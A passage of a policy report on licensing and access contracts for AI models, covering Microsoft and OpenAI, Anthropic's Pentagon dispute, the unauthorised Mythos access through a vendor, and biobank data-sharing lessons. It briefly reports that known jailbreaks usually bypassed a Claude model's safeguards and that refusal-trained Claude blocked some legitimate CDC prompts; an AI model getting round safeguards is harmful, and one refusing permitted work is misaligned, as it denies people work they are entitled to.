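The partnership also had a badly written trigger. The original 2019 contract, made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI. As Willison pointed out, an agreement like this depends on knowing when someone has achieved AGI. The companies first tried to solve this by having an independent panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

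In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly dropped the milestone from their agreement. OpenAI now has to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, whatever its technology achieves. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) puts the share at 20%, up to an undisclosed cap. A date is much easier to enforce than a milestone, especially when the two sides stand to gain billions of dollars from opposite answers about whether the milestone has been reached.

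Ordinary OpenAI customers may not use the service to build competing models, but Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI lets it pursue AGI alone or with other companies, even using OpenAI's technology. If it uses that technology, "compute thresholds" apply to its models until someone declares AGI. These are presumably ceilings on the computing power used in training. Microsoft described them as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they can't have constrained it much at first. It is easier to check whether a model exceeds such a ceiling than whether it "competes", but the number is not public.

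According to Waters (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the Musk case that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control. Microsoft therefore can't tell OpenAI what to train. It is unclear from the announcements whether OpenAI can check what Microsoft does with the weights. Microsoft evidently does more than resell finished models, since it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to cut the cost of its own products.

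Several other terms that a drafter would want to see are missing from the announcements:

- where Microsoft keeps copies of the weights, and which of its staff can open them
- whether OpenAI has a right to audit
- which company decides that a Microsoft customer has broken the use policy
- what Microsoft must delete when the licence ends, and whether that includes models it has fine-tuned or distilled by then

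The last item could be the most expensive. By 2032 Microsoft may have built OpenAI's technology into products that millions of people use, and a clause that only requires it to "cease use" would then be nearly unworkable. The parties could instead agree in advance that existing products may keep running for, say, two years, without any new training on the licensed weights.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could easily end their agreements over a breach. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to CentrumXP, and OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, and its *Form 10-K* (2026) records $6.5 billion of net gains on that investment in the same year. Because termination would hurt both companies so badly, a threat to terminate isn't very believable.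 Such a contract needs smaller penalties that a company might use, such as a fixed payment or a delay in receiving the next model.

### Claude on other companies' clouds

Anthropic sells Claude through the three largest cloud platforms, run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A host that serves the model from its own data centres needs a working copy of the weights there, although encryption and access controls may prevent its staff from reading the file. Amazon has long told users of Bedrock, its service for running AI models, that the models' developers can't see their prompts. This is good for customers with confidential data, but it leaves Anthropic relying on Amazon to notice when someone breaks the use policy.

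Anthropic has also announced a version of its own platform inside Amazon's cloud that buyers can use without additional credentials or contracts. This arrangement doesn't settle whose terms prevail if Amazon's and Anthropic's differ, or which company's staff may read a flagged conversation, so a university or hospital should ask about both before signing up.

A developer may keep little control over a model after delivering it to a government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the Defense Department or its main contractor, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or view the prompts. A monitoring system gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything.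 Anthropic also can't patch a deployed model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which the customer then has to install.

Commercial hosts may well leave Anthropic with more control than this. But any developer whose weights run on someone else's machines needs a contract to secure the controls it would otherwise apply itself. The contract should require the host to apply the use policy to its own customers, report serious violations, stop serving a model within a fixed number of hours of the developer's request, and delete retired versions. It should also name the people who can access the unencrypted weights.

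Exclusivity clauses need just as much care. Before April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that "stateless" API calls to OpenAI's models would run only on Microsoft's cloud, even if they arose from OpenAI's work with Amazon, according to a joint statement published by Microsoft. The service handles a stateless call without remembering earlier ones. A rival host could have tried to avoid the clause by adding some memory, and lawyers would then have had to argue about whether the software's design made the calls stateless.

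### Early access to Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic considered the model dangerous in the wrong hands because it was so good at finding software flaws. Those with access included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic also briefed officials at several US agencies and later extended access to government partners.

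The partners' contracts are not public, so it isn't clear how many employees at each company could use the model, whether partners could give their own suppliers access, or how quickly they had to report a problem. The only public details are that Anthropic chose the partners and limited what they could use the model for.

The first report of unauthorised use appeared two weeks later. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

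One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group then guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The members apparently didn't use Mythos for cybersecurity work, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

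Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the access extended further. The demonstration makes it very likely that the group was using Mythos. But the reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still end the access by closing accounts or moving the model.

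None of this required Apple, Goldman Sachs or any other partner to break its agreement. The weak point was a supplier that Anthropic needed for its own business and that isn't named in the early-access announcements. A provider can vet its partners for months and still be exposed through a company it hired for other work.

The Mercor leak revealed how a company names or locates its models. This information does not grant access by itself, and many confidentiality clauses treat it as unimportant, but it became useful once somebody inside a different supplier had a login. A provider should therefore assume that information leaked by its suppliers will be combined, and should not rely on a model's address being secret for any part of its security.

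The most useful clauses for subcontractors are ordinary ones. The recipient should list every subcontractor that can reach the model, get approval before adding one, and be liable for what its subcontractors do. Each person should have a separate login that is limited to the assigned project and expires when the assignment ends. Subcontractors should also have to report incidents directly to the provider, because a report that passes through two legal departments may take a week to arrive. The provider should hold its own vendors to the same rules, since a partner agreement can't cover them.

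### Testing agreements with governments

Some governments get early access to models to test them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, joint research on testing methods, and feedback from the institute on possible safety improvements. The institute did not publish the agreements with the announcement, which left out the details a drafter most needs, such as who may see the test results and whether the company can delay their publication.

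Britain has published more, but the documents are weaker. The government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 that refer to work with the UK's AI Security Institute. They are short and deal largely with other subjects, such as public services. They are also not legally binding, so a company that stopped providing models would face political embarrassment rather than a claim for damages.

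The institutes have still been able to publish unwelcome results. In November 2024 they reported jointly on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that known jailbreaks usually got past its safeguards. The report came out about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Publishing after release protects a developer's launch plans, but customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the findings.

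Governments can't promise secrecy in the same way a private evaluator can, because freedom of information laws in both countries let people request official records. Exemptions often protect commercial secrets, but a developer should still mark sensitive documents and ask for notice of any request that covers them, so it has time to object.

A clause on sharing within government is probably more important. The same government may be a developer's tester, customer and regulator, and may have the power to restrict a release. If the agreement does not limit how test results are used, another department could cite, in a procurement dispute, a weakness that the company revealed to a testing institute. The agreement should name the agencies that may receive the results and state what they may use them for, with an exception for urgent threats to public safety.

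### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's staff were already using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and those companies had agreed to a special usage policy. The policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

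In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording to be added to every Department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, "lawful" is a poor limit, because it permits whatever legislators failed to anticipate. Amodei offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

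The Department held that elected leaders and the military decide how to fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, but said that other vendors had never raised them. There are good arguments for the Department's position. Voters can remove a government but not Amodei, and a commander can't be expected to stop and ask a software company how it interprets "autonomous".

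One proposal made the dispute worse. According to Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Department, Anthropic suggested in December that the Department could call it in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Parties should write exceptions into the contract beforehand, let a named official on the customer's side make the decision, and have the customer report to the provider afterwards. The two restrictions also need careful definitions. For example, it is unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a system that picks fifty targets for an officer to approve with one click.

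Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Department would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

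### What the courts decided

The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts have reached opposite results.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
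| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on almost all claims, August 27 | For the Department by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Next step | An appeal by the government, expected at the time of the ruling | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the statute. The government's conduct weakened its case. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

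The appeals court gave the government's judgement much more weight. It found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Department's systems was a national security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the same judges had weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference during a war. That case was still open in November, and for now the Department can keep excluding Claude under the second statute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected in the California case.

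Neither court was asked to enforce the two restrictions. The California court said that the Department was free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals court that the government could "just not buy" a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). So even if Anthropic won completely, it still would not have the government as a customer that had agreed to its terms.

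### Restrictions on a customer the provider can't watch

The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no record of it, though it could have found out from a whistleblower or a newspaper. If it had then ended the contract, the copy already on the Department's machines would have kept working, so Anthropic's main threat was to withhold the next model.

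The lack of access helped Anthropic in court. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and evidence that it couldn't undermined the case for calling it a saboteur. But a provider without access also can't enforce restrictions remotely. Any customer with soldiers in the field is likely to insist on denying the provider access, so a provider that wants military business should expect to give up remote control and plan for it.

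That left Anthropic with the power to refuse the business, but how useful that power is depends on how much revenue a provider can afford to lose. The contract itself was worth up to $200 million, which a company of Anthropic's size could survive losing. The designations also threatened its contracts with other customers that sell to the government, and Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars' worth. A smaller company would probably have signed. Anthropic's refusal also didn't stop the Department from buying AI elsewhere, since OpenAI announced a deal with the Department within hours of the break.

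A provider can do somewhat better than a bare promise by training the model to refuse certain tasks, which works even on a sealed network. But models trained this way also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. A military unit may not be able to wait for a fix as a public health agency can. Training is also better suited to refusing a recognisable request, such as one for nerve agent recipes, than to detecting surveillance that someone has divided into thousands of routine database queries.

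The customer can also do the checking. Claude Gov already recorded a risk score for prompts that Anthropic wasn't allowed to see. A contract could require the Department's inspector general, who has the necessary clearances, to review a sample of high-scoring prompts every six months and certify to Anthropic whether any broke the restrictions. This would not reveal military operations to Anthropic or give it a veto. The certificate's reliability would depend on the inspector's independence, but it would be much better evidence than Anthropic would have without it.

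Finally, the parties should agree on how the contract will end before any dispute arises. Trump and Hegseth called the company a danger to the country, then demanded six more months of service from it, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if it didn't help. A transition clause could have set the length and price of that period and stated that the restrictions would apply until the Department deleted its last copy.

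## How biobanks and clinical databases write and police their agreements

Medical researchers were sharing files they couldn't monitor long before AI companies were. A biobank collects health information and biological samples from volunteers and lets outside scientists study them under a contract. Some biobanks have shared data this way for nearly twenty years, and they have published much more than AI companies about their contracts and what went wrong with them.

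### Four agreements compared

UK Biobank holds genetic data, medical records and questionnaires from 500,000 British volunteers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. Both approve each project before releasing any data.

Two other American arrangements require less. Under the health privacy rules, at 45 CFR 164.514(e), a hospital can share a "limited data set" for research without patients' permission if the recipient signs a data use agreement. The hospital must remove names, street addresses and other direct identifiers, but can keep dates and towns. MIMIC is a collection of records from a Boston hospital, many of them from intensive care. Researchers download it from PhysioNet, a website run from MIT, after supplying a reference and completing a training course.

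| Term | UK Biobank | NIH (dbGaP) | Limited data set | PhysioNet (MIMIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One approved health project, usually for three years | One approved project, renewable each year | Research, public health or health care operations, as the agreement specifies | Any lawful scientific research |
| Users | Researchers registered on the project | Named senior staff and the people they supervise | The agreement must identify who may use the data | The individual who applied |
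| Who signs | The institution | The lead researcher and an official who can bind the institution | The recipient | The individual |
| Identifying people | Banned | Banned | Banned, as is contacting them | Banned |
| Passing data on | Banned | Banned without NIH's written approval | Only as the agreement allows, with the same restrictions | Banned |
| Security | The institution must keep the data secure | A detailed federal standard | "Appropriate safeguards" | Reasonable care |
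| Results | Researchers return code and derived data | Annual progress report | No requirement | Researchers share the code behind their papers |
| End of project | Delete the data | Destroy the data, with a narrow exception | No requirement | No fixed end; duties outlast the agreement |
| Sanctions | Immediate termination, bans | Loss of access to all controlled datasets | The hospital must act on known violations | Loss of access |

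UK Biobank has moved responsibility towards the institution. Its *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012) bound both the institution and the lead researcher, on terms that neither could negotiate. Under its *Material Transfer Agreement* (2023), only the institution is a party, and the lead researcher signs to confirm having read it. The institution is responsible for its own researchers but not for collaborators elsewhere, whose institutions sign separately. UK Biobank can also terminate for an "anticipatory" breach (UK Biobank, 2022), such as when a researcher has announced a plan to share the data but has not yet shared it.

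NIH makes more people responsible. The lead researcher must have a permanent post at roughly the level of a tenure-track professor, and the application must name a senior IT official, who takes on the same duties as the scientists. Providers of model weights should also require a named IT official, because the person who runs the servers can usually do more to prevent a leak than the professor can. NIH also posts a summary of each project online, which takes little work and lets anyone compare a published paper with the project NIH approved.

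Several of NIH's other terms cover ordinary events that a drafter can easily forget. Recipients must report a breach within 24 hours of identifying it and send a detailed written account within three business days. A lead researcher who changes jobs must close the project and apply again from the new university. Without that clause, a scientist who moves could easily take a copy on a laptop. When a project ends, the institution may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data needed to support its published results, and the main duties continue for as long as it keeps that copy. AI researchers would need a similar exception, since a journal may ask questions about a paper after the provider has demanded deletion.

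UK Biobank requires researchers to return their code and derived data within six months of publication or 12 months of finishing the project, whichever comes first, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult (2020). For a model provider, the equivalent would be to require evaluation code or a list of the flaws researchers found.

The rules on limited data sets set no deadline for reporting a breach and don't require recipients to destroy anything. The contract mainly serves to bind people the privacy rules don't cover. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the rules cover hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them, but not a research body outside those groups. The rules also require a hospital that learns of a pattern of violations to try to stop them and, if that fails, to stop supplying data and report the problem to the government.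 By contrast, a company that licenses model weights could quietly tolerate a breach by a valuable customer.

### NIH's record of violations

By July 1, 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and identified 38 violations, about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Some weren't the recipients' fault, such as the few cases in which a configuration error sent approved users the wrong data.

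One of the 38 cases comes close to a successful recall. A university submitted a dataset that included someone who had withdrawn from the study, and later noticed the mistake. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) reports that NIH asked the 49 users who had downloaded the data to destroy their copies and all resulting analyses, and confirmed that they had. NIH knew exactly who had the file and none of the 49 had much reason to refuse, whereas nobody knows exactly who has a file shared by torrent, and some of those people would have reason to keep it.

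NIH confirmed another 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, according to GAO. Ten were papers that failed to cite the database, which the auditors didn't count as a security problem. In seven cases, researchers went beyond their approved project. Another seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server, and in three, people used the data without approval. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, including suspensions and compulsory plans to fix the problem, and was still investigating nine in September 2024. It often didn't penalize researchers who reported themselves and fixed the problem quickly, which seems wise because NIH relies heavily on self-reporting.

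Forty violations in almost six years is very few. NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year alone and approved roughly 78% of them, so the six-year total equals about 0.1% of that one year's approvals. But NIH learned of these violations only from researchers' annual and final reports, confessions and whistleblowers. It did not audit whether recipients encrypted the data or locked the server room unless it already suspected a problem. The most common violation was a missing citation, which anyone can spot by reading the paper. If a professor let an unapproved student copy the data, NIH would probably never find out.

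The auditors recommended that NIH monitor compliance proactively. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2022) had already asked for audits backed by civil and criminal penalties. NIH has mostly tightened the requirements for getting access instead. Since January 2025, recipients have had to meet the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171, and the University of California San Diego won't approve an application until the applicant's computers comply, according to UCSD's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*.

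In April 2024, NIH also told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran and three other countries. It doubted the identities of some applicants and said that reviewing so many requests took too much work. These countries had accounted for about 7% of requests in the 2023 fiscal year, but for none of the 40 confirmed violations. A ban by country takes little work to run, but it shuts out many honest scientists.

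### UK Biobank data for sale

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered analysis help or statistics that were already public, but UK Biobank (2026) acknowledged in a report by its oversight committee that three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One of the three advertised data on all 500,000 participants.

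| Exposure | How UK Biobank learned of it | Where it led | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listing | Anonymous email | A postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital, using a colleague's login | Hospital banned and told to delete its data |
| Second listing | Search of Xianyu after the email | A screenshot matched a project at two hospitals; the dataset matched a different project in Shanghai | The two hospitals banned while the investigation continues |
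| Third listing | The same search | A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital, using a registered researcher's login | Hospital banned |
| Training materials from a company called MUMDATA | A second anonymous email, after the news broke | A screenshot matched a project at Soochow University | UK Biobank demanded removal, deletion and an explanation |

UK Biobank already had systems to look for exposed data, but none of them detected the listings. Its independent risk expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the email. Once it had a sample, it could trace the data quickly, because the coded participant numbers in a screenshot were enough to identify a project, much as Google's marked AlphaFold 3 files should identify an applicant. But such marks show only where a copy came from. In the second case, UK Biobank still can't explain how one project's numbers ended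 up beside another project's data.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. This is plausible, since Alibaba removed the listings quickly, but there is little evidence for it. Much of the account comes from the hospitals, and UK Biobank says it can't verify that account independently. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained participants' records from one seller, so at least one offer was real.

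The three bans applied to whole institutions. This gives a hospital a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong, and a temporary employee may not care about losing access to UK Biobank. Many more researchers lost access on April 23, when UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone at the government's request. It emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom then worried about thesis deadlines. It expected to reopen the platform in early May. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that in late October it was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) lists a briefing on the staged reopening for December 16.

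Careless researchers had been exposing data for longer. Journals commonly require authors to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records with it to GitHub and similar sites, where anyone could copy them. UK Biobank pursues these cases, but it can't know who has already taken a copy.

UK Biobank also can't be sure how many old copies of its data exist. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the rules changed in August 2024, and about 700 institutions with expired agreements have not confirmed that they deleted it, despite reminders. Many of them may simply have ignored an email about a finished project. medConfidential (2026), a privacy campaign group, claims that all of the data has leaked. The published evidence doesn't establish that, but UK Biobank would struggle to disprove it without the 700 missing confirmations.

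The records contain no names or addresses, and UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without their own help. But it has warned that someone could cross-reference the data to identify participants who post their family trees online, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026).

### From sending copies to secure research environments

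UK Biobank sent researchers copies of its data for years because in 2012 it had no practical alternative. It opened a secure research environment in 2021, partly because whole genomes made the files too big to send. In 2024 it made that environment the default for all new projects.

Yet UK Biobank believes that the data in all three Xianyu listings came from this platform. The software stopped researchers from downloading the original files but let them export results, and nobody checked what the results files contained, so the ban on downloads still depended on researchers choosing to comply. The sellers apparently altered the records slightly and exported them as results.

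The missing part was an output check, in which a person or program inspects every file before it leaves. UK Biobank estimated that doing this by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Its chief executive, Collins, told researchers in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that they wouldn't be able to download any results at first, that limited manual checks would follow, and that an automated system should arrive by early 2027.

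NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health and genetic data from Americans, has more controls. Researchers must work on its cloud platform. The programme runs random audits, and the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. Researchers may not publish findings that correspond to fewer than 20 participants, according to GAO.

Secure environments make some research harder. Medical imaging researchers objected that UK Biobank's platform lacked the tools they needed, and about 200 institutions now have exemptions that let them keep downloaded data, typically until the end of 2026. Researchers who study a language model's internals would have the same complaint if a provider's platform didn't run their software.

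UK Biobank's experience suggests that a contract alone is a weak control once thousands of people have the file. But a platform still needs a contract. Two of the sellers used a colleague's login, and software can't easily tell whether an approved scientist is working on the approved question, so the rules on who may log in and what they may study still depend on the institution.

An output check should work better for model weights than for health records. Twenty facts about each of 500,000 people come to 10 million entries, or perhaps 50 megabytes, which could pass for an ordinary results file, but a large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes. UK Biobank's first idea in April was a strict limit on file sizes, according to DW, and that would suit weights rather well. The provider would need to limit each user's total exports over the whole project, because a thief could split the file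 into thousands of pieces. It would also need to watch for users exporting enough of the model's answers to distil it.

### Models trained on restricted data

A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a laboratory that deletes the patient records may still have some of them in its model. UK Biobank sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' data. Its committee asked for a faster review of the problem.

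NIH forbids users to pass on "data derivatives" without written approval and requires them to destroy these derivatives when the project ends. The definition covers anything that NIH designates, but its examples are altered genetic datasets and it doesn't mention AI. In a separate 2025 notice, NIH told researchers not to share generative models trained on controlled-access genomic data outside the approved project, or keep them after it ends, because the models may reveal their training data. This protects participants, but a laboratory could spend a year training a model, publish a paper about it and then have to destroy the weights that other scientists would need to check the work.

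PhysioNet has a better compromise. It asks researchers to treat models trained on MIMIC as sensitive and to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the records. Other scientists can then use the models if they qualify for the data. PhysioNet also tells users not to put the records into online services such as ChatGPT, because that would share the data with a third party.

Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, a template for organisations that want to share training data, takes the opposite approach. The recipient must delete the data at the end and release the trained model under an open-source licence, and the agreement does not restrict how the model is used. These terms are sensible for traffic counts but would be reckless for hospital records unless someone had first tested what the model had memorised.

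These rules can also conflict with an AI provider's terms. If a university fine-tunes a closed model on dbGaP data through the provider's API, NIH might treat the tuned weights on the provider's servers as a derivative shared with a company it hasn't approved. The university should name the provider in its application to NIH, and its contract should require the provider to delete the tuned weights at the university's request.

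### How well the comparison holds

Leaked health records are as hard to recall as leaked model weights, and in both cases the leak may come from a junior person at a respectable institution who never read the contract. The clauses on named users, job changes and rapid reporting therefore transfer well to contracts for model weights, though the means of enforcing them do so less well.

A university that mishandles NIH data risks losing access to every controlled-access dataset, as well as a claim for breach of contract. Scientists whom NIH funds to produce genomic data must also follow its sharing policy as a condition of the grant. In Britain, the data protection regulator has opened a criminal inquiry into whether a third party committed an offence over the Xianyu listings, and it can do so whether or not that person signed an agreement. UK Biobank is under pressure too. According to Pulse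 Today, it won't offer researchers any new linked health data, including records from family doctors, until it has the security measures agreed with the bodies that supply the data. An AI provider can withhold its next model from a university, but this may matter little if the university can download a decent open model.

Leaks of health records and of models also harm different people. A leaked health record hurts a patient, who can't change their genome and had no say in which laboratory received it. Participants can leave the study, and of the about 425,000 whom UK Biobank could contact, 158 had confirmed by May 22 that they wanted to. A leaked model costs the provider money and, if the model is dangerous, may hurt strangers who have never heard of the contract and have no way to withdraw. Concern for patients may be why two researchers wrote to UK Biobank. A provider shouldn't count on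 the same goodwill towards its trade secrets, although people might well report the theft of a model they thought was dangerous.

A biobank can make a leak less harmful by removing names from records before sharing them. Stolen records are then useful mainly to researchers and to anyone willing to work out whose they are. Filtering a model's training data helps in a similar way, but stolen weights are still useful to anyone who can run them.

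AI providers have one big advantage in that they can keep the number of recipients small. UK Biobank is meant to serve tens of thousands of scientists and can't visit them all. A provider that lends weights to ten laboratories could inspect each one every year. It could also refuse to send a new model until the laboratory had accounted for every copy of the old one. UK Biobank is only now making access conditional in this way. When the platform reopens, Collins will admit only institutions that are up to date with their training and annual reports and have deleted the data from finished projects. That will probably get more replies from the 700 institutions that haven't answered than another reminder would.

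## Which clauses a court would enforce

An AI provider usually has less to withhold after a breach than a biobank does, so it may need to go to court. Courts have had very little experience with these contracts. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that no developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude "in violation of our terms of service". Gizmodo pointed out that Anthropic hadn't accused them of anything definitively illegal.

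Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think developers have good reason to avoid going to court. They argue that copyright probably doesn't protect weights, so users may not need a licence. A provider can sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law may override a contract that recreates rights copyright withholds, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. US laws against circumventing technical locks and misusing computers add little protection. Henderson and Lemley were writing mainly about standard terms for the public, and their argument is much weaker for a signed agreement covering confidential weights.

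### Signing, clicking and downloading

A signature is the best evidence that a recipient agreed, provided the signer had authority to bind the institution. A click to accept is nearly as good. In Chabolla v. ClassPass (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, compared kinds of online terms. Clicking a box to accept the terms makes a contract, while a page that only links to them doesn't. A sign-in screen with a notice that continuing means agreeing falls in between.

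Downloading a model is, by itself, weak evidence that someone agreed to its licence. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), people had downloaded free software from a web page that mentioned the licence only below the download button. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that they hadn't agreed to it. The same reasoning weakens Meta's clause that treats using Llama as acceptance. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, so some users may never see the original terms. A company that has clearly read the terms and keeps using the model is easier to hold to them, so a provider that discovers an unlicensed user should send the licence straight away.

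Software now often accepts the licence terms, because researchers download weights with scripts and some ask an AI agent to do it. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) notes that contract law assumes human intent and consent. But most US states let a person's software form a contract even if nobody read the terms. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in August 2026 that when a customer sends Perplexity's AI agent to Amazon, the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). A researcher therefore probably can't escape a licence by blaming the agent that accepted it. A provider can avoid the argument by requiring a named person to click to accept the terms before the download link works.

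English courts also enforce signed and clicked terms. But if the recipient hasn't signed, the provider must draw special attention to any unusually harsh clause, such as an unlimited indemnity.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright protects what people create, but a model's weights come out of a training run. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody chooses the value of each weight. Henderson and Lemley compare this with the US Copyright Office's view of prompts, which the Office likens to instructions for a commissioned artist. Giving instructions doesn't make the customer the author. By the same reasoning, choosing the training data doesn't make a developer the author of the weights.

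They also argue that weights are functional, in effect a process for turning inputs into outputs. US copyright doesn't cover a process or method of operation, however someone writes it down.

A developer could reply that copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), an appeals court held that copying Apple's programs in that form could infringe, even though people can't read it, and someone who takes a weights file copies every number in it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from a program that people wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. This distinction seems right to me given how training works, and a court that follows the Copyright Office would probably accept it.

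Whether copyright protects the weights is harder to decide when a developer puts creative work into training, for example by paying people to write thousands of model answers. An appeals court held in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. But Thaler had named a machine as the only author, so the case doesn't settle what happens when people make many of the choices. The developer would own the copyright in the answers its staff wrote. To claim the weights on that basis, it would have to show that they still contain those answers, which developers usually deny when authors sue them over training data.

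The code that runs the model is a safer basis for a copyright claim than the weights, but not a very useful one, because anyone with the weights can load them with different software.

No US court had settled which terms in model weight licences are enforceable by August 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The paper also considers copyright in weights unlikely, relying on Henderson and Lemley. It found that 286 of the top 500 models used the Apache or MIT licence. Enforceability matters little to users of those models, but far more to a provider that wants to restrict what users do with its weights.

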